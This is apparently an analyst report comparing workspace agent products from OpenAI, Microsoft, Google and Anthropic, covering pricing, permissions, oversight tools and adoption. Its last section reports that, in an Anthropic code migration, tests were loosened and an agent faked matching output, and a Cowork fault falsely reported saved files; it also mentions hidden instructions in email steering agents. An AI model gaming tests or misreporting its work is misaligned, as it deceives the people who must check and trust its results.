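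These signs suggest, but do not establish, that OpenAI may eventually fold workspace agents into the newer products. It would first have to fill several gaps: team tasks are not listed for Edu, OpenAI has not documented a way for another company's software to start one through an API, and Business customers would also need an equivalent. A period with few release notes can also mean that a product needs little further work, although a November thread on OpenAI's community forum, "Custom per-action approvals missing from Workspace Agents", suggests that at least one user lacked an option described in the help article.

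The history of custom GPTs gives customers some idea of how much warning to expect. Enterprise workspaces without a deferral got three months between the September announcement and the planned retirement, and the replacement was not the one OpenAI had promised in April. When OpenAI moved GPTs to plugins, it carried over the instructions but not the access settings. A team starting a workspace agent now can prepare with little effort by keeping the report's rules in a skill, which it can reuse elsewhere, and recording the schedule, the connected accounts and the Slack settings.

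## Microsoft and Google: agents inside the office suite

OpenAI doesn't run a company's email and file services, so a workspace agent needs apps to reach them. Microsoft and Google run those services and the accounts that control who can open what, and both now sell agents that work inside their own office suites. A sales team that keeps its orders in Excel and talks in Microsoft Teams, or uses Google Sheets and Google Chat, could get its Friday report from one of those agents without buying anything from OpenAI.

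### Handing a task to Copilot Cowork

Microsoft 365 is an office suite that includes Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and the document store SharePoint. Microsoft sells the suite's AI assistant, Copilot, as a separate licence at a list price of $30 per person a month. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft made Home, a new starting page for Copilot, generally available. Home combines Chat, for quick questions, with Cowork, an agent for longer tasks, according to *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026). Autopilot, for agents that keep working on their own, had only begun to reach customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme.

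Buyers should check whether the features they saw at the conference are available yet. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features in 59 announcements and found that only 76 of the features were generally available. Most of those 76 were for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, not Word, Excel or Outlook.

Cowork has been generally available since June. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that follows the company, a user states the result they want, and Cowork plans the steps and works on them in the background across email, meetings, files and Teams. It pauses for approval before it acts. On Friday morning the analyst could ask it to compare the regions in the order workbook, draw the chart and draft a post for the sales channel.

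Cowork can also turn such a result into an app that colleagues can open. Microsoft suggests this for a tracker that a team rebuilds every week, and the Friday report is much like that. If the sales team could look up the regional totals at any time, it might not need the weekly post.

Cowork uses models from several companies. When Microsoft released it on 16 June, it ran on Anthropic models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). Customers in Frontier could also use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Microsoft was preparing a cheaper model of its own, Cowork 1. By mid-November, Microsoft had added GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2, all within a week, according to its *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026). A setting called Auto chooses the model and the effort for each task, and in Frontier it can divide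 a task among several models working at once. Cowork users can therefore choose a newer OpenAI model than GPT-5.6, the only model for which OpenAI publishes workspace-agent prices.

A Copilot licence includes no Cowork usage, according to itelio's *(Updated) Copilot Cowork generally available today*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators. Microsoft charges extra for each task, in Copilot Credits. It tells customers to forecast their bill by estimating how many light, medium and heavy requests each group of employees will make, multiplying each number by the cost of that type of request and adding up the results. This works for a large company with steady usage, but a team new to Cowork has to guess all three numbers.

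*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that from 1 December Microsoft would turn on usage billing by default for Copilot Business licences, which it sells to organisations with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user a month. At one cent per credit, the pay-as-you-go price for Copilot Studio, that allows up to $40 of extra spending per person a month, or $1,600 for a sales team of 40. Companies can turn usage billing off by setting the limit to zero. OpenAI's Business plan has a safer default, because work stops when the allowance runs out unless the company has chosen to buy credits.

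### Building the Friday report in Copilot Studio

Cowork suits a report that the analyst wants to shape as she goes. If the report has to appear even when she is away from her desk, she would do better to build an agent. People can make simple agents in Copilot by writing instructions and choosing files, much as they would a custom GPT. **Copilot Studio** is Microsoft's fuller builder. Its agents can start from a message, on a schedule or after an event such as a file arriving, and can act in other services. Microsoft says that since May they have also been able to operate a computer, which could help a company whose old order system has no API.

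Suppose the orders are in an Excel workbook in SharePoint. The analyst gives the agent the same instructions she would give a workspace agent, including the rule about regions that have not filed. She connects the workbook and the sales team's channel in Teams, schedules the agent for nine o'clock on Friday, and tests it on a week she has already written up. The agent then runs in Microsoft's cloud, even when her computer is off.

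The agent still needs someone's account to open the workbook. A Copilot Studio agent can use either the account of the person talking to it or a connection set up by its maker. Nobody is talking to it during a scheduled run, so it has to use the maker's connection. If the analyst sets up that connection with her own account, she runs the same risk as the head of sales did with the closure plan, even though Microsoft supplies both the agent and SharePoint. To avoid that risk, she needs an account that can open only the right folder.

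The company pays for the run itself by the credit. Microsoft's *Copilot Credits* lists a pay-as-you-go price of $0.01 per credit, billed at the end of the month for whatever the agents have used. Copilot Credits are unrelated to OpenAI's credits, so the 14 credits that the report uses in ChatGPT can't be used to estimate its cost with Microsoft. The run would have to use 56 Copilot Credits to match the 56 cents it costs on one of OpenAI's dollar contracts.

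### Agent 365 and other companies' agents

A large company may soon have hundreds of agents like this one, built by people who later change jobs. **Agent 365** is Microsoft's product for keeping track of them. In announcing it, Microsoft (2025) said companies should manage agents "the way you manage people", using the same security and identity systems. Agent 365 became generally available on 1 May 2026.

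Agent 365 keeps a registry of the organisation's agents and lets administrators control what each can access. It can also give an agent its own identity, so the company's systems treat it as a separate account holder. Without one, an agent that acts as its user leaves records under the user's name, and an auditor who finds a deleted file can't tell which of them deleted it. 365 Community's *Agent 365 AMA Decoded*, a write-up of a question session on the product, recommends registering an identity for every agent and then deciding whether it should act as its user or independently. An agent that acts independently without a registered identity still appears in the registry, but the company loses fine-grained control over its permissions and a clean audit trail.

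According to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs 27 July 2026* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's answers to customers, organisations can synchronise agents from other vendors' platforms into the registry, though the premium features vary with the type of agent and how closely it connects. 365 Community explains that a company can monitor agents built with Google's Gemini Enterprise, for example by adding Microsoft's monitoring code to them.

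Agent 365's coverage of OpenAI's products is narrower. The blog A Guide to Cloud listed a public preview in June that extended Agent 365 to Codex and to OpenClaw, another agent, when they run on employees' computers. Workspace agents run on OpenAI's servers, so this preview may not detect @sales-metrics. Even from a complete registry entry, IT would mainly learn that the agent exists. OpenAI's settings would still determine which actions it can take in Google Drive.

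Agent 365 costs $15 per user a month, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs 1 June 2026* (2026). It is also included in Microsoft 365 E7, Microsoft's most comprehensive bundle, but not in the widely used E3 and E5 bundles. Microsoft says people need a licence if they use agents that act on their behalf, but administrators and builders who don't use such agents need none. If all 40 salespeople used such agents, the company would pay $600 a month for oversight, on top of any charges for the agents' work.

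### Building it in Google Workspace Studio

Google Workspace, Google's office suite, includes Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets and Chat and is unrelated to a ChatGPT workspace. Its tool for building automations, **Workspace Studio**, previously called Workspace Flows, arrived in December 2025. Each automation, or flow, has a starter (an event or a schedule) followed by a series of steps. People can adapt a template, choose the steps by hand or describe the flow they want. Given a description, Gemini, Google's AI model, "will try to create it", according to Google's *Tips to create flows with AI*.

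For the Friday report, the analyst picks a weekly schedule as the starter. She adds a step that asks Gemini to compare the regions and write the summary, and another that sends the result to the team. Google recommends a test run before she turns the flow on. If the test works, she sees the message "Run Completed", which means that the steps finished, though the totals could still be wrong.

A flow is closer to automation with fixed steps than a workspace agent is. Gemini interprets the data within a step, but the analyst sets the order of the steps in advance. If the north files late, the flow probably won't look elsewhere for the missing figures unless she has added a step for that. However, the fixed order makes a flow easier to check than a workspace agent.

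The team's shared workbook may be a bigger obstacle. longform.social, a technology blog, describes almost the same flow, which emails a summary every Friday of a Google Sheet that several co-workers update. But in August, Google warned in its help pages that flows fail if they use shared drives, shared folders or spreadsheets with the IMPORTRANGE function, and that files must be private to the flow's owner. IMPORTRANGE copies data from one spreadsheet into another, so using it to pull the team's orders into a private sheet would fail too. Google may have relaxed these rules since, or may not apply them to every step, so the analyst should test the flow with the team's real workbook before she designs anything around it.

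### Whose permissions a flow uses

Google creates separate credentials for each Workspace Studio flow, limited to the part of the owner's access that the flow's steps need (Quinney, 2026, *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*). A flow that only sends email can't open Drive, so a hidden instruction in a message can't make it search there.

A flow might still find sensitive files within a permitted service. If the head of sales built a flow that reads Drive, it might find the plan to close the northern office, because she can open that plan. Google also lets administrators write a rule that stops Gemini from using files with a certain label, such as "Financial". Another kind of rule checks which data a flow has used and who would see a step's output, then allows the step, blocks it or requires confirmation.

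That last control covers a gap in OpenAI's action constraints, which can limit where an agent sends a message but don't track which files the message's contents came from. A rule about labelled files could catch the closure plan before it reached 40 salespeople, but only if somebody had labelled the plan. Quinney describes the design but gives no results from attacks on it, so its strength against a determined attacker is unknown.

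When an administrator requires approval before a flow sends sensitive material outside the company, Google sends the request to the flow's owner, who can find it on a page that collects such requests. OpenAI sends its approval requests to end users instead.

Audit records for each flow include the flow's ID and its owner's name. Administrators can choose whether colleagues see an action under the flow's name or the owner's. If something goes wrong, they can withdraw one flow's access to Drive or pause every flow in the company.

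Google doesn't charge for each run of a flow. Studio is included in Google's business, enterprise and education plans, with a daily limit on each user's runs. Users who keep reaching it can turn flows off or run them less often, and an add-on called AI Expanded Access has raised the limits since July. A flow accidentally set to run every minute would therefore hit the limit instead of producing a large bill, but it might use up runs that the user's other flows need. Google suggests that administrators set an alert for more than 100 runs in an hour.

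### Gemini Enterprise and the announcements of April

Studio automates routine tasks for people who already use Google Workspace. **Gemini Enterprise**, a broader product from Google Cloud, gives employees an app for using AI agents with their company's data.

Google announced a major expansion of its agent products at its Cloud Next conference in April 2026, the same week OpenAI launched workspace agents. *Welcome to Google Cloud Next '26* (Kurian, 2026) lists several additions that closely match what OpenAI was offering, including skills, agents that can work for long periods, and Agent Designer, which lets employees build agents. Google also added an Inbox that collects the agents' activity in one place, which would be useful to a manager with several agents waiting for decisions. OpenAI's launch had no obvious equivalent. For engineers, Google introduced the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform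 for building agents and running them on a large scale.

Six months later, on 8 October, Google introduced a single agent, called Gemini, which answers questions, carries out office work, makes images and writes code. According to *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026), it works inside Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Chat and Calendar, with the same memory and skills in each. It was for enterprise customers, according to *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’* (Li, 2026). Microsoft had taken much the same direction with Home, and OpenAI with ChatGPT Work. All three companies seem to have concluded that most employees would rather describe a job in one place than choose between products.

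Gemini Enterprise is probably more than the sales team needs for the Friday report alone. It becomes more attractive if the report must also draw on customer records or an order database outside Google's office suite. Customers pay for it by subscription. In August, *Google targets AI cost efficiency with new FinOps features for Gemini Enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Google had added subscription options and cost controls as customers' AI bills rose.

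| | Copilot Cowork | Copilot Studio agent | Workspace Studio flow | Gemini Enterprise agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | A person's request | A message, schedule or event | A schedule or event | A person's request, after which some agents work for long periods |
| Where it runs | Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft's cloud | Google's cloud | Google's cloud |
| Whose permissions it uses | Those of the person who asked | The user's, the maker's or its own | A limited part of its owner's | Depends on the connection to each source |
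| How Microsoft or Google charges | Copilot licence plus credits | Credits | Google Workspace plan, with daily limits | Subscription |

### How many people use them

Microsoft released its first Copilot sales figure in January 2026, reporting 15 million paid seats among 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers (Foley, 2026). The total rose to 20 million in April and passed 30 million in July. Directions on Microsoft (2026) put the July figure at roughly 7% of subscribers and noted that many customers were getting discounts of 20 to 40%.

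In October, Millward reported that daily users were up nearly 50% on the previous quarter and more than fivefold on the year before. These rates are impressive, but Microsoft gave no new number of users, and without a starting number nobody outside the company can calculate the number of daily users.

The most damaging figure for Microsoft is that only 20 to 30% of people with a paid licence use Copilot in a given week, though the figure's origin is uncertain. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* attributes it to an internal memo in which Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, told staff that the product must "earn the right to exist". Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere but barely anyone bought it* attributes the same range to surveys of enterprises. At that rate, April's 20 million seats would mean 4 to 6 million weekly users.

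Microsoft (2026) said on its July earnings call that average weekly engagement with Copilot was "on par with Outlook and Teams", but it didn't define engagement. Both accounts could be true if some licence holders use Copilot heavily while many others ignore it. Microsoft has also helped pay for customers' training. The Information reported that it did so for the city of Raleigh's staff. A consultant who negotiates such deals said the company sometimes commits tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to training when a customer buys many seats.

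Microsoft named its largest customers on the same call:

| Organisation | What Microsoft reported on 29 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| NHS England | Rolling out Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff |
| EY | Deployed the E7 bundle to 400,000 employees |
| KPMG | Expanding Copilot across a workforce of more than 276,000 |
| HSBC | Committed to 200,000 Copilot seats |

Ten other organisations, including Boeing, Procter & Gamble and Wells Fargo, had each bought at least 60,000 seats. Most of these are purchases or plans, so they are better evidence of buyers' confidence than of employees' use. The NHS decision followed a trial that Microsoft said had saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day. That would be about 9% of an eight-hour shift, but Microsoft did not explain on the call how the trial had measured the time saved.

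Figures for agents are harder to interpret. Microsoft said in November that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 were using Cowork, including AMD, BlackRock and Chevron. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 used Gemini Enterprise, according to CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (2026). A company of 100,000 people may count as a user in either figure even if only one department has started a trial.

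Microsoft also reported that customers had registered nearly 40 million agents in Agent 365 within two months, across tens of thousands of companies, or roughly 400 to 2,000 agents per company. The total probably includes many agents that someone tried once or that other software created, since employees seem unlikely to have set up that many for regular work. GrowwStacks' *Google Workspace Studio* repeats Google's figure of 20 million tasks in 30 days among early users of Studio. GrowwStacks sells automation services, and a task could be as small as labelling an email.

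These numbers aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which cover Codex as a whole. But UC Today's *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption* cites an estimate for all three companies from the research firm Sensor Tower, which put daily users in February at about 6 million for Copilot, 82 million for Gemini and 440 million for ChatGPT. Personal use must account for much of ChatGPT's total, so the estimate better indicates which assistant people already know than which agents their employers have adopted.

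### Whether owning the suite is an advantage

Microsoft argues that the company that stores people's work can give an AI model the best understanding of it. Spataro writes that Microsoft 365 gains 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files every week. Since no model can read all of that, Microsoft built **Work IQ**, a system that selects what is relevant to a task. If a user asked why orders fell in the north, Copilot might find a customer's complaint in an email, a delayed delivery in a Teams chat and the figures in a workbook. A workspace agent could find the same information only if somebody had connected all three sources and the agent searched them.

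In Microsoft's own tests, Cowork was on average 30 to 40% cheaper per request than Anthropic's Claude Cowork connected to Microsoft 365, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide*. A saving of that size is plausible if Work IQ sends the model less irrelevant text. But Microsoft sells Cowork, and a lower price per request doesn't show that the answers were as good. The comparison covers usage, not the Copilot licence that Cowork users also need.

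Control over permissions is a stronger argument. Because Google runs the whole system, it can give each flow its own narrow credentials, show the flow's name beside its actions in Workspace, and check a file's label before Gemini reads it. OpenAI can restrict the requests its agents send to Drive, but it can't change how Drive displays or records them. This could reasonably decide the purchase for a bank or hospital that works mostly in one suite.

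Owning the office suite has been much less effective at getting people to use the agents. Microsoft could put Copilot in front of 450 million subscribers and still had to discount it, pay for training and reorganise the product. Employees may open ChatGPT out of habit even when another assistant is built into their email. The recent growth in seats suggests that distribution helps once a product improves, though the discounts make this effect hard to isolate.

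Many companies also keep their work in more than one suite. A company might have its sales orders in Google Drive, the contracts of a recently acquired firm in SharePoint, and its conversations in Slack. A workspace agent can connect to all three, and its builder can write one set of rules for a report that draws on them. Microsoft and Google don't have the same reason as OpenAI to make each other's files easy to use.

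The difference is one of degree, since both suites now connect to outside systems. Cowork has plugins for other business systems, and Microsoft says its sales skills can work with any company's customer records. OpenAI doesn't require customers to keep their files in a particular place, but it supplies only its own models for workspace agents. A Copilot customer can switch models without moving its files. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in July that "every model is substitutable".

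### What OpenAI needs from its rivals

An agent that works across office suites depends on the companies that own them. The metrics reporter can read the orders only if Google gives OpenAI's software access to Drive, on terms that Google sets.

Google has recently made that access easier and more formal. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), published on 24 November, announced that the company's own MCP servers for Workspace were generally available. Outside agents can use them to work in Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets and several other services without a custom connection. Google also introduced two usage tiers for its Workspace interfaces and new terms for AI tools. It says the tiers give large developers a more predictable way to get higher quotas, which are limits on how many requests their software can make. The tiers also give Google a clear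 way to limit a competitor's usage.

The new servers can return a summary prepared by Google instead of the raw data, which should reduce an outside agent's token use and cost. A summary works well for a question like what a customer complained about in a long email thread. It could be a drawback for the Friday report, because the agent needs the individual orders to calculate a total and can't check figures that Google's tool has left out.

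Microsoft charges for the equivalent, Work IQ, when other software uses it through its API. Since 16 June, it has billed this use in Copilot Credits, based on usage (Microsoft, 2026). A company that wants an outside agent to use Work IQ as Copilot does could therefore pay the agent's maker for tokens and Microsoft for finding the right documents.

The dependence is mutual. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models in Copilot, and it told investors that ChatGPT uses Web IQ, Microsoft's service for giving agents information from the web. Google also benefits when customers can use their preferred agent without leaving Workspace. Abruptly cutting off access would hurt customers who pay both sides, so gradual changes to prices, quotas and features seem more likely.

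Some of those changes may reach a working agent without the customer doing anything. Google points out that agents that look up its tools each time they run will automatically benefit from improvements to those tools. Changes with unexpected effects will reach them the same way, so a team whose agent relies on Google's servers should keep a test workbook with known totals and run the agent on it from time to time.

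## Anthropic: Claude as a colleague and as a platform

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has no office suite. Microsoft offers Anthropic's Claude models inside Copilot, but Anthropic also sells agents directly. A ChatGPT workspace agent combines instructions, connections, a schedule and a way for colleagues to reach it. Anthropic mostly sells these separately. Claude Cowork does office tasks for one person, plugins let teams share their procedures, and Claude Managed Agents lets developers build and host their own agents.

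### From one folder on a Mac to the cloud

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Mac users on its Max plan. Once the user gave it access to a folder, Claude planned a task and then read, edited and created files there, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026). The work ran on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Anthropic listed this isolation among the product's safety features, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files*.

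Anthropic has since moved most of this work to its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Cowork became generally available on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI launched workspace agents. Web and mobile versions, which run sessions in the cloud, followed on 7 July, two days before ChatGPT Work. Since September, Anthropic has been merging Cowork into ordinary Claude chat so that people can hand over a larger task without first choosing a mode.

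A Cowork task now starts with a plan. Claude splits the work if needed, runs code in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and may run several sub-agents at once. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Claude accesses files on the user's computer through the Claude desktop app, which must be open.

### The Friday report for one person

The sales analyst could give Cowork the same instructions she wrote for her workspace agent, connect Google Drive and schedule the task for every Friday. One of the sample prompts in Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* is for nearly the same job. It tells Claude to build a marketing report every Monday, flag anything that moved by more than 10%, and note any figures it couldn't retrieve.

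Each scheduled run is a separate Cowork session that uses the connectors and plugins the analyst has set up. It can run with her computer off, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. Because the task reads Drive through her connection, it can open whatever she can.

She also chooses how closely Claude checks with her:

- **Manual** asks before each action unless she has already approved that tool.
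- **Auto** lets most actions go ahead after an automated safety check.
- **Skip** removes both the questions and the check, except for tools she has set to "Always ask".

Anthropic is making Auto the default on its Team plan, while most new tasks on Enterprise start in Manual. The company acknowledges that the automated check can miss risky actions, and suggests Manual for work involving money, important files or messages sent in the user's name. A report emailed to 40 people under the analyst's name counts as such a message.

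If the analyst sets a tool to "Always ask", a scheduled run may wait for her answer or finish without the tool. Anthropic is more explicit about this than OpenAI, but a run that finishes without saving its chart may still look complete until someone looks for the chart. She can approve a tool for every run of one task, but according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, organisations block standing approvals for write actions in Cowork by default. She should therefore watch the first Friday run before relying on the next one.

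A Team seat starts at $20 a month and includes Cowork up to a usage limit, which agent tasks use up faster than chat does. Beyond that limit, Team customers pay the same rates as developers. Enterprise customers pay for all usage on top of the seat price. Since November, eligible Enterprise customers have been able to tag projects with a cost code and see most of the spending under each one, which would help a sales department work out what its reports cost.

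### Routines, for work that another program starts

Cowork's scheduled tasks run at set times, even if orders are late. Routines in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can instead start when the orders arrive. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* defines a **routine** as a saved prompt with a code repository and connectors, which runs on a schedule, after an API call or in response to an event. Anthropic now calls routines "scheduled tasks", the name it also uses for Cowork's simpler version.

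Each routine with an API trigger has its own web address. The company's order system could send a request there when the week's orders are complete, much as it would to a workspace agent's API channel. A routine can have several triggers, so the same report could also run every Friday evening as a fallback.

The feature is still a programmer's tool. Anthropic's examples include fixing a bug overnight and reviewing proposed code changes. Its earlier guide, *Automate work with routines*, describes every routine as having at least one repository. With either company, the analyst would need an engineer for the API call, but with OpenAI she could then maintain the agent herself.

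### What a team can share without programming

Of the things a team can share in Claude without writing code, a plugin is the closest match to a workspace agent. It can include skills, connectors and sub-agents. The analyst could put her rules for the report, including the one about regions that haven't filed, into a skill, and an owner of the company's Claude account could add the plugin containing it to the company's private marketplace. The owner can let members install the plugin, install it for them, or make it compulsory. Enterprise administrators can choose differently for each group, for example by giving the plugin to sales and hiding it from finance.

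A plugin lets people share a method without sharing an agent. Each of the eight regional managers would run the report through their own connections, so it wouldn't reveal the plan to close the northern office to anyone who can't already open it. But the managers would also have eight schedules and eight sets of results. Their reports should still follow the same rules when somebody updates the plugin, whereas the rules in shared copies of a ChatGPT Work task can diverge.

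Other kinds of sharing are more limited. Members can't share a Cowork session. On 30 November, Anthropic brought redesigned projects to Team and Enterprise in beta. Each has one main conversation that distributes work across several parallel threads, but the new projects aren't shared with other members, according to the copy of the announcement in Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026). Teams can still share the older "classic" projects, which hold common files and instructions, but each person starts their own chats. Custom GPTs worked in roughly the same way. Claude Tag, which works inside Slack, is closer to a shared colleague.

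A dashboard may be a better way to share the Friday figures than any agent. Anthropic made Claude Data generally available on 10 November. Colleagues who open a shared dashboard can see current numbers without access to the underlying data, according to Releasebot's *Claude Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's posts. They see only the results of queries the dashboard's owner approved and can't run others with the owner's access. The head of sales could therefore share regional totals without exposing everything else her account can reach, which an agent-owned account in Slack can't guarantee. A data team can also certify one definition of each metric, so two reports are less likely to differ on returned orders. Live sharing and certified definitions are both in beta, and Claude Data needs a connection to something like a data warehouse or customer database, so the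 analyst's workbook in Drive may not be enough.

In Claude Meetings, a beta, Claude joins Google Meet calls and uses each participant's tools with that person's permission. When somebody makes a request aloud, Claude checks who is speaking. This is safer than the shared account that OpenAI's agents need in Slack, but the answer still appears in a chat that everyone on the call can read. If the head of sales approved a search of her Drive without thinking, everyone in the meeting could see the closure plan.

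### Managed Agents, for developers

A company that wants one agent with its own access, serving many people, can build it with Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic supplies the **harness**, the software that repeatedly calls the model, carries out its tool requests and keeps track of the work. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* divides the system into four parts:

- The **agent** is the model with its instructions, tools and skills.
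- The **environment** determines where its code runs.
- A **session** is one running instance of the agent.
- **Events** are the messages that pass between the agent and the customer's own program.

For the Friday report, an engineer would define the agent once. When the data was ready, the order system would start a session and send it a message. Managed Agents streams the results back as the agent works and stores the full history for later retrieval. OpenAI's API for workspace agents can start the report but can't return it, so an engineer who wants to put the figures on an internal website would find this much easier with Anthropic. The analyst, however, would have no builder to open in the sales team's chat tool, so she would probably ask the engineer for each change.

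The developer also decides whose access the agent uses. Anthropic keeps credentials in a vault outside the environment where the agent's code runs, and a separate program adds them to approved requests. As with OpenAI's agents, this protects the Drive password, but the Drive connection can still be misused. Developers can also restrict an environment to approved internet hosts.

Anthropic charges the model's normal token rates plus $0.08 for each hour a session runs, according to its *Claude Model Pricing*. A ten-minute run of the Friday report would add just over a cent in hourly fees, so the choice of model affects the cost more. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, the metrics reporter's 60,000 tokens of new input and 12,000 of output would cost 96 cents before cached input, twice as much as with GPT-5.6 on an OpenAI dollar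 contract. However, Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most office work, and the two companies' models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

| | Cowork | Cowork scheduled task | Claude Code routine | Managed Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | A person's request | A schedule, or a person | A schedule, API call or GitHub event | A customer's program or a schedule |
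| Where it runs | Anthropic's cloud or the person's computer | Normally Anthropic's cloud | Anthropic's cloud | Anthropic's cloud, Amazon's, or the customer's own systems |
| Whose permissions it uses | The person's | Its creator's | Its creator's | Credentials the developer supplies |
| How Anthropic charges | Plan and usage | Plan and usage | Plan and usage | Tokens plus running time |

Managed Agents was still in beta in late November. Because the hosted service stores each session, it doesn't qualify for Anthropic's zero-data-retention terms or for the agreement that US health organisations need before sharing patient data. Anthropic has responded by offering more places to run it. A private beta announced on 12 November lets customers host the whole service themselves, and a preview on Amazon Bedrock followed in early December. Amazon operates the Bedrock version and charges for the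 model and computing, but not for the agent software.

### On the analyst's computer or in the cloud

Cowork sessions can run in the cloud or on the user's own computer, and the default depends on the plan. Team customers get cloud sessions by default. Enterprise employees start with sessions on their own computers, and an owner has to turn on cloud sessions.

A local session suits a workbook that exists only on the analyst's desktop. A cloud session can open the workbook only through the desktop app, so it loses access to the file when she closes her laptop. OpenAI's workspace agents can't open it at all. A cloud session is more dependable for work that uses only Drive and other online services. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's local scheduled tasks start only while the app is open and the computer is awake. An Enterprise analyst whose company hasn't allowed cloud sessions would presumably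 face the same restriction with her Friday report.

The difference in risk is less obvious. Both arrangements run Claude's code in an isolated environment, so a faulty program shouldn't damage the rest of the analyst's computer, but this doesn't protect anything she has connected. If she gives Claude her sales folder and asks it to tidy up, it could overwrite the order workbook under either arrangement. Claude needs her explicit permission to delete files permanently, but a bad edit can do as much harm as a deletion. A cloud task with no local folders can't affect her laptop, but a mistake in the team's shared Drive would affect 40 people. Working on a copy of the folder is a simple precaution in both cases.

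Security teams also see different things:

| | Local session | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | On the employee's computer, where administrators can't centrally delete it | In the employee's Claude account |
| Company security software | Can monitor the virtual machine, in beta | Can't monitor the session's environment |
| US patient data | Covered on Enterprise with the right configuration | Not available under that configuration |

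Anthropic's network restrictions don't apply to web search or connectors in both places, so an administrator who blocks unfamiliar websites hasn't necessarily stopped Claude from sending data through a connected email account.

### Two coding agents, two ideas of an office agent

Anthropic's own staff were using Claude Code for office work before Cowork existed. In Anthropic's *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork*, one employee describes learning what a terminal was and, within a week, building workflows that did 30-minute tasks in 30 seconds. This is one enthusiast's story, told to promote the product, but it helps explain why Anthropic made Cowork, which uses the same underlying design as Claude Code without the terminal.

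Managed Agents also grew out of Claude Code. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that developers first built their own agents from Claude Code's machinery, which already gave an agent files to work in, a saved state and activity logs. They then needed somewhere to run those agents at scale. OpenAI reused Codex for similar reasons.

OpenAI made the agent something a team owns, with editors, published versions and a handle in Slack. Anthropic gave each employee an assistant and let companies distribute instructions to it. OpenAI's approach works better when an analyst is away, because her colleagues can edit the same agent. Anthropic's makes it harder to accidentally give everyone in a channel one person's access. Their newer products are more alike. ChatGPT Work and Cowork both do long tasks for one person, and Claude Duet, a preview that Anthropic opened to individual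 subscribers in October, is a proactive agent much like OpenAI's dots.

Workspace agents run only on OpenAI's servers, whereas a bank could run Anthropic's Managed Agents in its own data centre. Self-hosting is for organisations with engineers, and a 40-person sales team is unlikely to use it for a weekly chart.

### Customers and their results

Anthropic named several business customers in November and December 2026. The first three in the table describe using Claude for office work, and the others were early users of Managed Agents on Amazon Bedrock.

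| Customer | Work | Reported result | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Solutions | Slides, commentary and checks for financial forecasts | About 10 hours per cycle cut to under 30 minutes | 10 November |
| Gusto | Turning negotiated terms into contracts | Over a week cut to hours | 10 November |
| HubSpot | Preparing for customer calls and following up | Draft emails within 30 minutes of a call | 10 November |
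| Above Security | A demanding agent called Discovery | Same accuracy at 41% lower model cost | 2 December |
| Nomura Research Institute | Business processes that need human approval | Work resumed correctly after waiting overnight | 2 December |
| Ripple | Reviewing software releases | From first tests to scheduled agents in days | 2 December |

Accenture's legal department and Datadog's product managers also endorsed Claude, without giving numbers. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so their accounts are little evidence of how often such projects fail. The time savings are plausible for assembling documents, which software does faster than people. It is less clear whether the reported times include checking the result. At Gusto, an employee still reviews anything the parties negotiated.

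Anthropic's broadest growth figure, a roughly 1,800-fold increase in requests to its main API between early 2024 and autumn 2026, is also hard to translate into customer numbers. The total includes requests from Anthropic's own apps, and a coding agent can make hundreds of requests in one session, so the growth reflects the shift from chatbots to agents as well as new business.

Companies can collect better evidence about their own use of Claude. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes usage data for each employee and logs of whether a person or an automatic setting approved each action. A manager could use the logs to see whether employees are still reading Claude's requests or whether the requests are now approved automatically.

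### Faults that Anthropic has documented

Anthropic's engineers have described what went wrong when they used Claude to rewrite the company's main API in another programming language. In April, the new version passed about 98% of its tests, but on real traffic only about a quarter of its inputs matched the old system's. Engineers also found more than 100 places where the converted tests had become less strict. An engineer rejected one fix in which an agent made the two versions match by copying missing text into the new one, which should have fetched the text from another service.

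In the same way, an office agent could pass the analyst's check with the wrong week's orders if the check only tests whether the regional figures add up to the total.

Some faults have been more ordinary. Anthropic's release notes from the start of December list fixes for two of them. Cloud Cowork sessions could wrongly report that a file had been saved in a connected folder, and a reply waiting for permission could run again after a restart. Either fault could spoil a Friday report without an obvious error.

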